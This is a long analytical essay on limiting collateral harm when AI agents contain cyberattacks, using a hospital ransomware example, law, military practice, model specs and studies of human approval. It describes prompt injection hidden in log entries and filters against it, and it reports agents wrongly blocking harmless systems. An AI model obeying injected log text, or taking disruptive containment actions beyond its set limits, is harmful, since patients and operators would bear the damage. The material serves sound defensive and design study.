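Software's intentions are hard to establish. A designer could instead ask whether the plan would still work if the bystanders escaped harm, and perhaps test this in a digital twin. Load shedding would also pass this test, because the grid recovers when demand falls, even if full batteries keep the disconnected homes running. Critics would reply that losing power is the harm, and that the operator intends to cut the power. The test avoids this objection only if the loss of power counts as separate from the suffering it causes.

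Another view is that people have a right not to be used for others' benefit without their consent. It differs from double effect in the Birds Point case, because the farmers' suffering did nothing to lower the river but the plan still needed their land. The easements matter a great deal on this view because they record an owner's agreement. In the hospital, the agent could isolate the infected server without using anyone, but it would need the maternity unit's permission before borrowing that unit's spare server. Taken strictly, the view would forbid borrowing the spare server without permission even to save the whole hospital. Most of its defenders therefore allow exceptions when the alternative is catastrophic, but they disagree about how bad it has to be.

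A fourth approach is to judge a policy by whether it distributes risk fairly. Suppose the hospital has 200 patients, and without automatic isolation each faces a 4 in 10,000 risk of serious harm from ransomware. Isolation lowers this risk to 1 in 10,000 but itself adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 for the 190 patients on ordinary wards and 6 in 10,000 for the ten in intensive care. The expected number of seriously harmed patients falls from 0.08 to 0.045, but the total risk for each intensive care patient rises from 4 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000.

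Those ten patients could reasonably object that the policy makes everyone else safer by putting them at greater risk. The hospital could meet the objection by giving intensive care its own offline copy of the records, which might cost little. If no such remedy existed, a strict rule against making anyone worse off would deny the other 190 a large benefit. It seems more reasonable to let the hospital adopt the policy if it has done what it can for the ten and the extra risk to them stays small.

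### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Armed forces have turned proportionality into a procedure. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Before a planned strike, US analysts check whether the weapon's effects would reach any civilian buildings. If so, they consider a smaller weapon, a different angle or another time of day. They then estimate how many civilians would still die, and if the estimate exceeds a set number, the decision goes to a higher authority.

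During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. Senior officials may have been right each time, or commanders may have sent up only their strongest cases, but the record shows that requiring senior approval doesn't guarantee restraint.

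The estimate also assumes the target is correct. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, because the military had mistaken an aid worker for a militant. Estimating accurately who is nearby can't correct that kind of error. Similarly, a perfect map of the wards wouldn't help an agent that had mistaken a backup for ransomware.

A hospital could let its agent cause up to, say, 5 ward-hours of harm without asking and require the engineer's consent for more. But the hospital may have less time than military planners, who often have hours or days to refine a strike. In the earlier example, real ransomware does 25 ward-hours of damage in the twenty minutes the engineer takes to look, so the hospital would have to count that damage in deciding when to require consent.

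### Rules chosen at leisure

The law makes allowances for people who have to decide quickly. In the Duluth case, the Minnesota court required only ordinary care from the crew, not "the highest human intelligence" or an attempt at every possible manoeuvre.

A programmed rule seems to deserve no such allowance. Whoever set the hospital agent's threshold probably had time to ask the wards what they needed. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar point about self-driving cars. A driver who swerves into a cyclist in panic has made a terrible mistake, but a car programmed to swerve that way carries out a decision that somebody made in advance.

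The argument holds for bad rules, but it doesn't show that deciding in advance is wrong. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an action right, from an excuse, which leaves the action wrong but reduces the blame. Sudden pressure is only an excuse. If isolating the server is the right response, planning it beforehand doesn't make it wrong. It only means the designer can't use panic as an excuse if the threshold turns out to be careless.

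Two recent American rulings went further and refused the necessity defence to a government that had planned its emergency action. Both concern two dams that the Corps of Engineers operates west of Houston. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 30 inches of rain around them. The Corps' manual required it to release water once the reservoirs passed set levels and were still rising. Around midnight on 28 August, the Corps began releasing water under this rule for the first time, and the water flooded homes downstream.

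In *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (2026), the government pleaded necessity in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims for flooding properties downstream of two reservoirs, estimating that a dam failure would have put 600,000 lives at risk. The court held that the defence requires an actual emergency and an imminent danger, and found neither. The water behind the larger reservoir's dam peaked at about 109 feet, and the Army Corps of Engineers had put the risk of failure at zero below 111.6 feet. The flooding had followed a rule written years earlier, so the court saw it as planned. The government has to pay the owners of the 12 test properties, in amounts the court has yet to decide.

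The officer in command had testified that the Corps couldn't wait, because a dam's failure is almost impossible to stop once it is imminent. This is a serious problem for any legal test based on imminence. Releasing water was most useful early, when the danger may not yet have looked imminent, and the same is true of a response agent acting before ransomware spreads.

However, the ruling was about who pays, and the homeowners never claimed that opening the gates was unreasonable. The court also accepted that a planned action can sometimes count as necessity, as when US forces deliberated for days before destroying oil depots in the Philippines to keep the advancing Japanese army from using them. In *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit had reached a similar result for homes upstream of the same dams. When the Corps planned the dams, it chose not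 to buy all the land that a severe storm would flood, because it expected to save more in interest than it would lose in damage. The appeals court held that the government can't make a few owners bear a burden that the public should share.

Legal Planet's *When is a Flood a Government Taking* (2019) defends the government's side of the upstream case. It argues that officials need the freedom to balance risks between groups, and that buying easements in the 1940s would have paid the ranchers and farmers of the time, not today's homeowners. The Corps planned carefully and has to pay, while Geary improvised in San Francisco and paid nothing. If planning creates liability, officials might prefer not to plan. But the Corps could have bought easements, as it did at Birds Point, and an organisation with years to prepare can usually do something for the people it expects to harm.

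The argument about rules chosen at leisure fits a protective relay well because its designers settled everything in advance, but it fits a language-model agent less well. Suppose the agent discovers that the records server also controls the oxygen alarms, which nobody had written down, and has a minute to decide what to do. The hospital delegated such decisions to the agent without considering this case, much as it delegates decisions to the doctor in charge of a night shift. It seems unfair to judge the result as if a committee had spent a month on it.

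People get leeway under pressure because fear clouds their judgement and because they lack time and information. Software doesn't panic, but it can be just as short of time and information, so it is reasonable to judge an agent's choice by what it could have found out in the time it had.

But the hospital chose the model, its tools and the limits on its actions, and it knew that surprises would happen. It could have forbidden the agent to isolate any server before checking its connections, and it could have tested the agent first. In OpenSec, GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless company websites. A company that saw those results and deployed the model unchanged could hardly call the next blocked website unforeseeable. The same model may also run in hundreds of hospitals and could repeat one bad judgement across them, which a single panicking engineer can't do.

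The allowance should therefore cover the agent's judgement in a new situation but not the limits its owners set beforehand, and it should shrink as they learn how the agent behaves. If the agent isolates the records server during a backup in March and the hospital changes nothing, the hospital can't claim to be surprised when the same thing happens in April.

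## Writing the limit into an AI agent

Limits that an owner sets beforehand help only if software can check them. "Do no excessive harm" is too vague to check. The hospital has to say whose harm counts, how much is too much, and what the agent should do when every option is bad.

### A limit for each group

One way to write this down is as a constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option among those that meet a set of conditions:

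```
maximise     E[ S(a) ]
subject to   E[ H_g(a) ] ≤ d_g    for every group g
             P( H(a) > L ) ≤ ε
```

Here *a* is an action, such as isolating the records server, and *S*(*a*) is the damage it would avoid. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *H_g*(*a*) is the collateral harm to group *g*, and *d_g* is the most the hospital will accept for that group. *H*(*a*) is the total harm to all groups, *L* is a level of harm the hospital considers catastrophic, and ε (epsilon) is the highest chance of exceeding *L* that it will tolerate.

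Suppose isolating the server causes 10 ward-hours of disruption, as before, and 2 of them fall on intensive care because its staff rely on the records most. The hospital sets a limit of 1 ward-hour for intensive care and 12 for the other eleven wards combined. Isolation breaks the first limit, so the agent can't choose it. A single limit of 13 for the whole hospital would allow isolation, but also an action that put all 13 ward-hours on intensive care.

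How well the limits work depends on how the hospital draws the groups. If all twelve wards form one group, intensive care gets no special protection. If every patient is a separate group, almost any action will break somebody's limit. The limits also have to cover a period, such as one night, or the agent could cut off the wards one at a time and stay within the limit at every step.

As written, the formula ignores harm below the limits. If isolation would avoid 7.5 ward-hours of damage and a hold would avoid 7.4, the agent would choose isolation whenever the limits allowed it, even though isolation does ten times as much harm. The remedy is to subtract each action's collateral harm from the damage it avoids, leaving out any harm that waiting would have caused anyway.

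The last condition is needed because a rare disaster can have little effect on the average. A 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 5,000 ward-hours of harm adds only 5 ward-hours to an action's average harm. With *L* at 1,000 ward-hours and ε at 1 in 10,000, the agent couldn't take that action. The hospital would need about 30,000 trouble-free isolations to confirm with 95% confidence that a risk is that low, so it will have to enforce this condition by removing known causes of disaster.

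### When no action meets every limit

Only emergency actions cause collateral harm, so waiting always satisfies the formula. This can hurt the people the limits are meant to protect. Suppose the encryption runs inside the database's own process, so no hold will work, and the probability of ransomware is 0.95. If intensive care bears a fifth of all harm, it loses 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 ward-hours on average from waiting and 2 from isolation. By ruling out isolation, the limit of 1 ward-hour more than triples intensive care's average loss.

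A better limit applies to how much more harm a group suffers from the action than from waiting. At *p* = 0.95, isolation leaves intensive care 4.65 ward-hours better off than waiting, so the limit allows it. At *p* = 0.1, intensive care loses only 0.7 ward-hours from waiting, so isolation adds 1.3 and exceeds the limit. Because this limit depends on *p*, an attacker who can forge evidence of ransomware can loosen it.

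The hospital could instead cap the total harm to intensive care, whether the attack or the agent causes it. Then there may be no permitted option, since both 2 and 6.65 exceed the cap of 1. An optimisation program would just return an error, and what happened next would depend on how the software handled that error, not on a decision by the hospital. The hospital should choose a fallback in advance, for example by telling the agent to minimise the harm to intensive care first and then the harm to everyone else.

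### Simpler checks and how they fail

Because predictions of collateral harm are still unproven, the hospital also needs simpler checks that each enforce part of the formula.

A list of protected assets names machines the agent must never isolate. It is easy to enforce, but it protects machines rather than people. If the records server is on the list but the network switch it connects through isn't, the agent can still take the records offline by isolating the switch. A rule that names the service ("the wards must be able to read patient records") prevents this if the agent has an accurate map of what the service depends on.

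An agent can satisfy an evidence requirement and still pick the wrong target, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in OpenSec. The rule should specify what the evidence has to show, for example, that files on the server no longer open.

Capping the number of targets keeps a faulty agent from taking down the whole hospital. But if the cap is five isolations an hour, an attacker can set off alarms on five unimportant laptops and then attack a server. Separate caps for laptops and servers would help.

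Automatic expiry limits how long an action lasts, unless the agent can keep renewing it. An expiry date on the agent's own authority is different, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of its instructions for its models, required every agreed task to have a "shutdown timer", after which the model would stop acting until somebody confirmed a new scope. If that timer ran out while the records server was isolated, the agent would lose its authority to reconnect the server.

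A runtime shield can enforce any of these rules from outside the agent, but it needs a better fallback than doing nothing, the only one Malik's grid shield had. A shield that checks each action separately can also miss harm that builds up across actions. For example, twelve permitted commands that each block one ward's connection to the records server together isolate the server.

Designers can also penalise side effects instead of forbidding them. The agent then maximises *S* − *λH*, where *λ* (lambda) is the weight given to each ward-hour of collateral harm. This avoids abrupt cutoffs but sets no ceiling on harm. With *λ* at 3, an agent that expected to avoid 3,000 ward-hours of damage would accept almost 1,000 ward-hours of collateral harm, even if it all fell on intensive care.

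Side effects are also hard to define. One approach penalises every difference between what happens and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But in an emergency the agent acts in order to make a difference, so every file it saved from encryption would count against it. The penalty should cover only specific losses, such as a ward left without its records.

### A language model with six commands

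A closed list of permitted actions stops an agent from inventing commands. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built one for a language model that responds to security alerts (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). The model reads an incident summary and a log excerpt. It can then submit a request to block a network address, end a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template.

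The model specifies the action and the target but never writes the command. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, such as a correctly formatted address. It then inserts the target into a template and scans the resulting command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters. A limit on actions per cycle and a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again prevent a burst of alerts from triggering too many containments at once.

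Attackers can write instructions into logs, so a second layer filters the model's input and output. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 adversarial prompts disguised as log entries and 1,000 harmless log lines. The unprotected model, a fairly small one with 14 billion parameters, recognised 25% of the adversarial entries. The filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless line. It also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a request that passes needs three model calls instead of one. Using a smaller model to decide which requests needed the full filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but this setup caught only 58% of the adversarial entries.

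Most of the adversarial prompts came from collections of harmful requests for testing chatbots, so the 94.5% figure is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a subtler lie, such as a log entry describing the records server as a test machine. The filter may also create a new weakness, because a blocked entry never reaches the main model. Unless the system passes blocked incidents to someone else, an attacker could plant an obvious injection to stop the agent from analysing a real attack.

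In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. Thirty-six correctly blocked the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords. One was meant to end a malicious process, but the model took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected the action. The other four responded to a misused account by blocking the attacker's address instead of disabling the account.

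Koutidis and colleagues count those four as contained, because blocking an address is on the list. But a command can pass both the list and the format check no matter who else uses the address. If the attacker had come in through a hospital's VPN, the same valid command could have locked out every doctor working from home. The list also includes deleting files, which may be impossible to undo. The system held all 41 actions for a person's approval and carried out none, so the test couldn't measure collateral harm.

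The model took 19 to 58 seconds after an alert to propose an action. In the hospital example, a 58-second delay would add about 1.2 ward-hours of damage if the damage grew steadily. That delay is tolerable for the records server but far too long for a power grid.

### What developers tell their models

A hospital that builds its agent on a general-purpose model also inherits the developer's written instructions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution.

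The 2025 Model Spec required the model to limit side effects by keeping each action proportionate to its objective and preferring options that were easy to reverse and caused little disruption, including to people other than the user. Before an irreversible step, the model was to consider precautions such as a backup or a trial run. It was never to go beyond the scope it had agreed with the user, even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest.

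OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. The new one is based on five values, one of which is to minimise harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

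*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list of changes that makes the control of side effects a "user-level principle", which a user can explicitly override. It used to be a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. In the hospital, the user is the security team, and the patients who would bear the side effects have no say. The practical difference may be small, since the 2025 edition already let users and the model agree on acceptable side effects. Mowshowitz reports that an AI model also found no functional change, but he still regrets the move.

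Anthropic relies more openly on discretion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company "generally favor[s] cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". The company's reasoning, as quoted in Fortune (2026), is that models have to generalise from broad principles to cope with new situations. Lawfare describes the result as a set of high-level values that don't precisely dictate what to do.

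These principles leave the hardest questions about the records server open. "Proportionate" doesn't settle whether 2 ward-hours in intensive care are too many. A preference for reversible actions doesn't help, because both options can do permanent harm. Isolating the server can delay a treatment, and waiting can let ransomware destroy records. Asking the user first is good advice for booking a trip, but here an answer takes twenty minutes. If isolating the server was outside the agreed scope, the 2025 Model Spec clearly required the agent to leave it connected and ask. That rule protects the hospital from an overreaching agent but leaves it exposed to the ransomware while the agent waits.

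Models also don't always follow their instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of compliance with its Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover many topics, from safety to tone, so they don't show how a model would behave during an attack. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition of the Model Spec. A hospital using a specialised security model has a further reason for caution, because the online version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit the document.

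OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on personal agents, called dots, that combine rules the user sets with a separate check before the agent acts. A hospital can likewise combine its own written limits with a separate check.

### A policy for the records server

The policy below states the earlier numbers in a form that a separate program could enforce. Like the proportionality test in law, it requires checking for a less harmful option before weighing the harm of isolation.

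```
EVERY 10 SECONDS:

  p = probability of ransomware,
      using only logs that the server cannot change

  IF p < 0.04:
      keep watching

  ELSE:
      call the engineer

      IF a hold is available and has not failed:
          apply the hold for 20 minutes

      ELSE IF p > 0.29
          AND two different kinds of detector agree
          AND every ward has paper charts ready
          AND isolation costs intensive care at most
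              1 ward-hour more than waiting
          AND isolation costs the other wards at most
              5 ward-hours more than waiting
          AND no other clinical server is isolated:
              isolate the server for 30 minutes

      ELSE:
          leave the server connected
          tell the wards to get paper charts ready

WHEN a hold or an isolation expires:
  repeat the checks
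  renew it if they still pass, up to three times
  otherwise release the server

NEVER:
  power off the server, delete files or edit this policy
```

On an ordinary night, the 0.29 threshold is stricter than the two group limits. The group limits matter when one group depends on the server more than usual. If isolation would make intensive care lose 6 ward-hours instead of 2, that ward would lose 1.6 more ward-hours than if the agent waited at *p* = 0.4, so the policy would forbid isolation.

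Suppose a detector that watches files raises an alarm at 3:00, which puts *p* at 0.09. The policy calls the engineer and stops the server from writing to other machines. At 3:03, a detector that watches network traffic also raises an alarm, because data from the server is still reaching the pharmacy by another route. The hold has failed, and *p* is now 0.91. All the wards have their charts ready, and isolation would mean 2 lost ward-hours in intensive care, compared with about 6 lost by waiting. The policy isolates the server. The engineer confirms the ransomware at 3:20, so isolating the server before confirmation has denied the attacker 17 minutes.

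On another night, the ransomware runs inside the database's own process, so no hold is available. Both detectors agree, and *p* is 0.95. Eleven wards have their charts ready, but the twelfth doesn't, because it is closed for repainting and has no patients. Under the policy, the agent leaves the server connected and tells the wards to get their charts ready, but nobody is on the closed ward to do it. Because of this empty ward, the hospital loses an average of 33.25 ward-hours by waiting, about 23 more than the 10 it would have lost by isolating the server.

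### Fixed rules or discretion

Changing "every ward" to "every ward with patients" would fix this case, but not others that nobody has thought of. The best argument for discretion is that no list of conditions can cover everything people might come to depend on. A language model that read the ward list would probably notice that the twelfth ward was closed and that the condition served no purpose there. It might also stop an isolation that the policy allows, for instance after discovering that the server runs the oxygen alarms.

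The best argument for fixed rules is that other people can plan around them. The wards can read the policy, object to it and print their charts. The hospital can test the policy on records from a thousand nights before letting the agent act on it, and once staff correct a mistake, it stays corrected. An attacker also can't argue the agent out of a numerical threshold. If the agent may skip the chart check for a closed ward, an attacker could get it to skip the check by forging a notice that the ward has closed.

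The choice depends largely on how often the agent would be right when it broke a rule. Suppose a justified exception to the chart rule saves 23 ward-hours, while a mistaken one leaves patients without their drug charts, which the hospital counts as a loss of 100 ward-hours. Exceptions are then worth allowing only if the agent is right more than 100/123, or about 81%, of the time. The frequent wrong containments in OpenSec give little reason to assume it would be right that often. Newer models may do better, and the hospital can find out by testing them on simulated nights with closed wards, forged notices and unlisted oxygen alarms.

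Until an agent passes such a test, its discretion should be narrow. It could choose freely among holds, and it could skip the chart check for a ward if the admissions system, which the attacker can't write to, showed no patients there. It should never be able to raise the limit for intensive care. It also shouldn't be free to wait whenever it is unsure, because at *p* = 0.95 an unjustified delay loses the same 23 ward-hours as the closed ward did.

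## Human approval, veto and advance authorisation

The hospital's policy is to call the engineer as soon as ransomware looks possible, but the agent can isolate the server without the engineer's consent. A more cautious hospital would make the agent wait for consent. Whether waiting protects patients depends mostly on how quickly the engineer can answer and whether the engineer's judgement is better than the agent's.

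### Four arrangements

An organisation can involve a person before, during or after an emergency action.

| Arrangement | When the agent acts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | After a person agrees | The agent never acts |
| Veto | When a set time runs out, unless a person objects | The agent acts, but late |
| Review afterwards | At once | The action stands until it expires or somebody looks at it |
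| Advance authorisation | At once, if the action and the conditions are on an agreed list | Listed actions go ahead and all others wait |

Approval is worth waiting for only if the person's check prevents more harm than the attack does in the meantime. In the hospital, real ransomware does 25 ward-hours of damage in twenty minutes, or 1.25 a minute if it grows steadily. Let *q* be the share of false alarms that the engineer would catch, and *t* the number of minutes the engineer takes. With *C* at 10 ward-hours as before, waiting for approval is worthwhile when

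*q*(1 − *p*)*C* > 1.25*pt*

If the engineer catches every false alarm, the time available at *p* = 0.3 is almost 19 minutes. At *p* = 0.91, after two detectors have agreed, it is 47 seconds. An engineer who needs 20 minutes is too slow in both cases, but only slightly in the first. One who is already at a desk and needs five minutes is worth waiting for at 0.3 but not at 0.91. These times are overestimates, because the formula leaves out real attacks that a person wrongly dismisses.

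A veto limits the delay. At *p* = 0.3, a two-minute window adds an average of 0.75 lost ward-hours, while vetoes could save up to 7, so the window is worthwhile if the engineer would stop more than about 11% of false isolations in time. At *p* = 0.91, the window adds 2.3 lost ward-hours and vetoes could save at most 0.9. If the engineer is asleep at home, nobody will object within two minutes, and the window only gives the attacker more time.

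When a person reviews the action afterwards, a slow answer hurts the bystanders instead, which is why an isolation should expire by itself.

Advance authorisation lets a person decide without time pressure, but requires them to foresee what will matter. Protective relays on a power grid are a simple example. The grid can fail within seconds, too fast for approval or a veto, so the relays act on settings that engineers chose beforehand.

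Attackers can also lock out the person who oversees the agent. In Marcio Enriquez's laboratory attack, Defender disabled every account on the network, including the administrator's. If the agent needs approval, such a lockout prevents it from acting. If it acts unless somebody objects, the lockout removes the only person who could stop a false containment.

If the engineer doesn't respond, a hold is usually the best option. While it works, the engineer can take the full twenty minutes with little disruption to the wards, and the hospital can require approval for isolating the server without giving the ransomware time to spread. The decision is harder when the hold fails or none is available.

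### What the cyber agencies advise

Most official advice favours approval. In May 2026, the Australian agency ASD's ACSC and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It calls for a person's approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. It says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. It also advises organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

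Taken literally, this guidance would keep an agent away from the records server altogether, because it recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It covers AI agents in general, including those that handle purchasing or customer support, where stopping to ask often causes little more than delay. The hospital would lose more than "efficiency" by waiting while ransomware spreads.

CISA helped to write that guidance, but its alert of 30 November 2026 has a different emphasis. The alert concerns intruders who use language-model tools to attack faster, and in it CISA tells organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The trade press described this as a call for advance authorisation (Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

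The description is fair, but the alert authorises people to act and doesn't endorse unattended containment by an AI agent. At the hospital, the engineer could isolate the server without first waking the head of IT for permission, but somebody would still have to wake the engineer, who would then need time to log in and look.

The nine-agency guidance of December 2025 is stricter about machinery that controls physical processes. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI's active control unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But operators also can't approve a response to a problem they haven't noticed. If the AI performs badly, the agencies say, the process should revert to ordinary automation or manual control. On a grid, this would mean that the relays stay in control while an AI controller is failing or waiting for an answer. The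 agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would make manual control a less reliable fallback each year.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and suggests denying them by default if the supervisors are unreachable. That default is sensible for a payment, which can usually wait until morning, but for the records server, denying every action would let the ransomware keep running.

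### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

The May guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Doing this for the hospital removes most of the apparent conflict with CISA's alert.

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Reversible in time? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one process, or apply another hold | Small | Usually | Advance authorisation for the agent, with review the next day |
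| Isolate an office laptop | Small | Usually | The same, with automatic expiry |
| Isolate the records server while a hold is working | Large | Not for every patient | The engineer approves |
| Isolate the records server after a hold has failed | Large | Not for every patient | Disputed |
| Delete files or logs | Possibly permanent | No | A person always approves |

The hospital's policy can't be fully reconciled with the two documents in the disputed row, where it lets the agent isolate the server unattended if several conditions hold. The May guidance says agents shouldn't take high-impact actions "without prior human approval". The hospital could argue that it gave this approval when it adopted the policy. But the guidance also calls for approval at decision points during the agent's work, so it probably means approval of the particular action. CISA's alert would let an authorised engineer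 isolate the server at once, but it doesn't extend that permission to the agent.

A hospital that wants to follow both could employ a night analyst with authority to isolate the server. Suppose the analyst answers within one minute. At *p* = 0.91, that delay loses 1.1 ward-hours on average, and a perfect analyst would save 0.9 by catching false alarms. The hospital would therefore lose only about 0.2 ward-hours by requiring approval, a small loss in return for having a person who might notice something the policy left out. A small clinic that can't afford a night shift would lose far more by requiring approval, so it has a better case for letting the agent act alone.

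Advance authorisation also needs careful wording. IMDA's framework includes an example from Terminal 3, a company whose agent runs a monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the largest total it may pay out. Protected hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The hospital's equivalent would name the servers, the evidence required and the longest permitted isolation. It would lapse after a month unless the wards agreed to it again, because a ward's dependence on a server can change.

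In another example from the framework, users of Tencent's coding agent can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but the agent has to ask again if a later command starts the same way and adds a suspicious second step. Likewise, permission to block one computer's traffic shouldn't become permission to block a network switch merely because the commands look alike.

### Japan's exception for urgent action

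Japan has put a similar compromise into law, though for police officers and soldiers rather than AI agents. Its active cyber defence law, enacted in May 2025, lets them enter a computer involved in an attack and disable the malicious software on it. The computer's owner may well be a bystander, since attackers often work through hijacked machines. The cabinet chose 1 October 2026 as the start date for these operations (Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026)).

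Under Japan's active cyber defence bill, officers normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can notify it afterwards, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* explains. The bill's text, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, allows this only when there is no time to ask for approval, such as when a computer is already sending traffic that could seriously disrupt a critical system. The commission then checks whether the officers acted properly and, where necessary, sends their superiors recommended changes.

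Two of the bill's other duties protect bystanders directly. Officers must not needlessly obstruct anyone's legitimate business, and they must normally tell the computer's administrator promptly what they did. A hospital could copy the second duty by having its agent notify every affected ward as soon as it isolates a server, so that nurses don't waste time restarting their computers.

Officers must consult the foreign minister first unless they have good reason to think the computer is in Japan, and the bill makes no exception for lack of time. Under a guideline on these operations from Japan's National Security Council, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the council discusses a response policy for a whole campaign of attacks and the ministries coordinate beforehand, so that each later action can be quick. Ministers report the actions to the council afterwards.

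Officers could come to use the urgency exception routinely, because harmful traffic may often be flowing by the time they discover it and the commission can only make recommendations. Publishing how often they skip prior approval would show whether this is happening.

### How well people judge under pressure

All this advice assumes that a person who approves an action also judges it, but experiments give reason to doubt this. People tend to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), calls this tendency automation bias.

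In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

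Experts can also act too readily on a false automated warning. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. A false message warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, although the pilots said afterwards that such a message alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire and that leaving the engine idling would be safer. About two-thirds also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, so asking an approver later why they agreed may not reveal what happened.

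Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how 27 pilots handled ice forming on an aircraft, a problem that leaves little time to think. Accurate advice from a computer helped the pilots, but inaccurate advice made them do worse than pilots who had no computer advice. For systems that can be wrong, Sarter and Schroeder favoured showing pilots the state of the aircraft over telling them what to do.

Real emergencies can be even shorter. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. A person made the final decision but, with that training and so little time, had little chance of disagreeing with the system.

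People also pay less attention when requests are repeated. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied the reminders that an electronic record system showed to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop. With coding agents, people seem to develop the opposite habit of agreeing automatically. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests.

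None of these studies had a security engineer approve a containment action proposed by an AI agent. The pilots and students could see the evidence directly, while the hospital's engineer would have to get it through the agent or from the logs. That could make the engineer more dependent on the agent, or more suspicious of it.

### The case against nominal approval

If people mostly agree with the machine, requiring their approval may delay action without adding judgement. If an engineer catches 35% of false alarms, as the students did with bad recommendations, waiting for approval at *p* = 0.3 is worthwhile for up to 6.5 minutes instead of almost 19. If the engineer catches none (*q* = 0), no delay is worthwhile.

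Nominal approval also shifts blame to the person who approves. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb responsibility for a system they barely control. If the engineer clicks "approve" at 3:04 based on a two-line summary, the inquiry will hold the engineer responsible, and the hospital may never ask why its agent mistook a backup for ransomware.

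A high approval rate doesn't prove that human approval is a formality. If an agent is right 93% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 93% of its requests. Even a reviewer who stops only one action in a hundred may be worth having if that action would have disconnected an intensive care unit. Reviewers who judge badly with a poor display might also do better with a good one.

IMDA suggests monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since rare rejections and very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. Both measures are ambiguous in an emergency, when a quick yes may be what the hospital needs. A better test is to plant false requests in drills. If the engineer approves 13 out of 20 requests to isolate a healthy server, the hospital can estimate *q* and work out whether approval is worth the delay.

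The hospital can also try to raise *q*. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who knew they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Two-person crews, however, made about as many of these errors as people working alone. The form of the request probably matters too. "Isolate records server? Yes/No" invites agreement. "4,000 files rewritten in one minute; a backup was due to start at 3:00; isolation would cut off twelve wards" gives the engineer a reason to check the backup first.

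I find the case against nominal approval convincing when the attack is spreading and no hold works, because even a good engineer then has less than a minute to decide. It is much weaker while a hold is working, since the delay does little harm and the engineer has time to judge. The hospital should therefore request approval only when a hold is working. An engineer who gets two requests a month is more likely to read them than one who gets forty a night.

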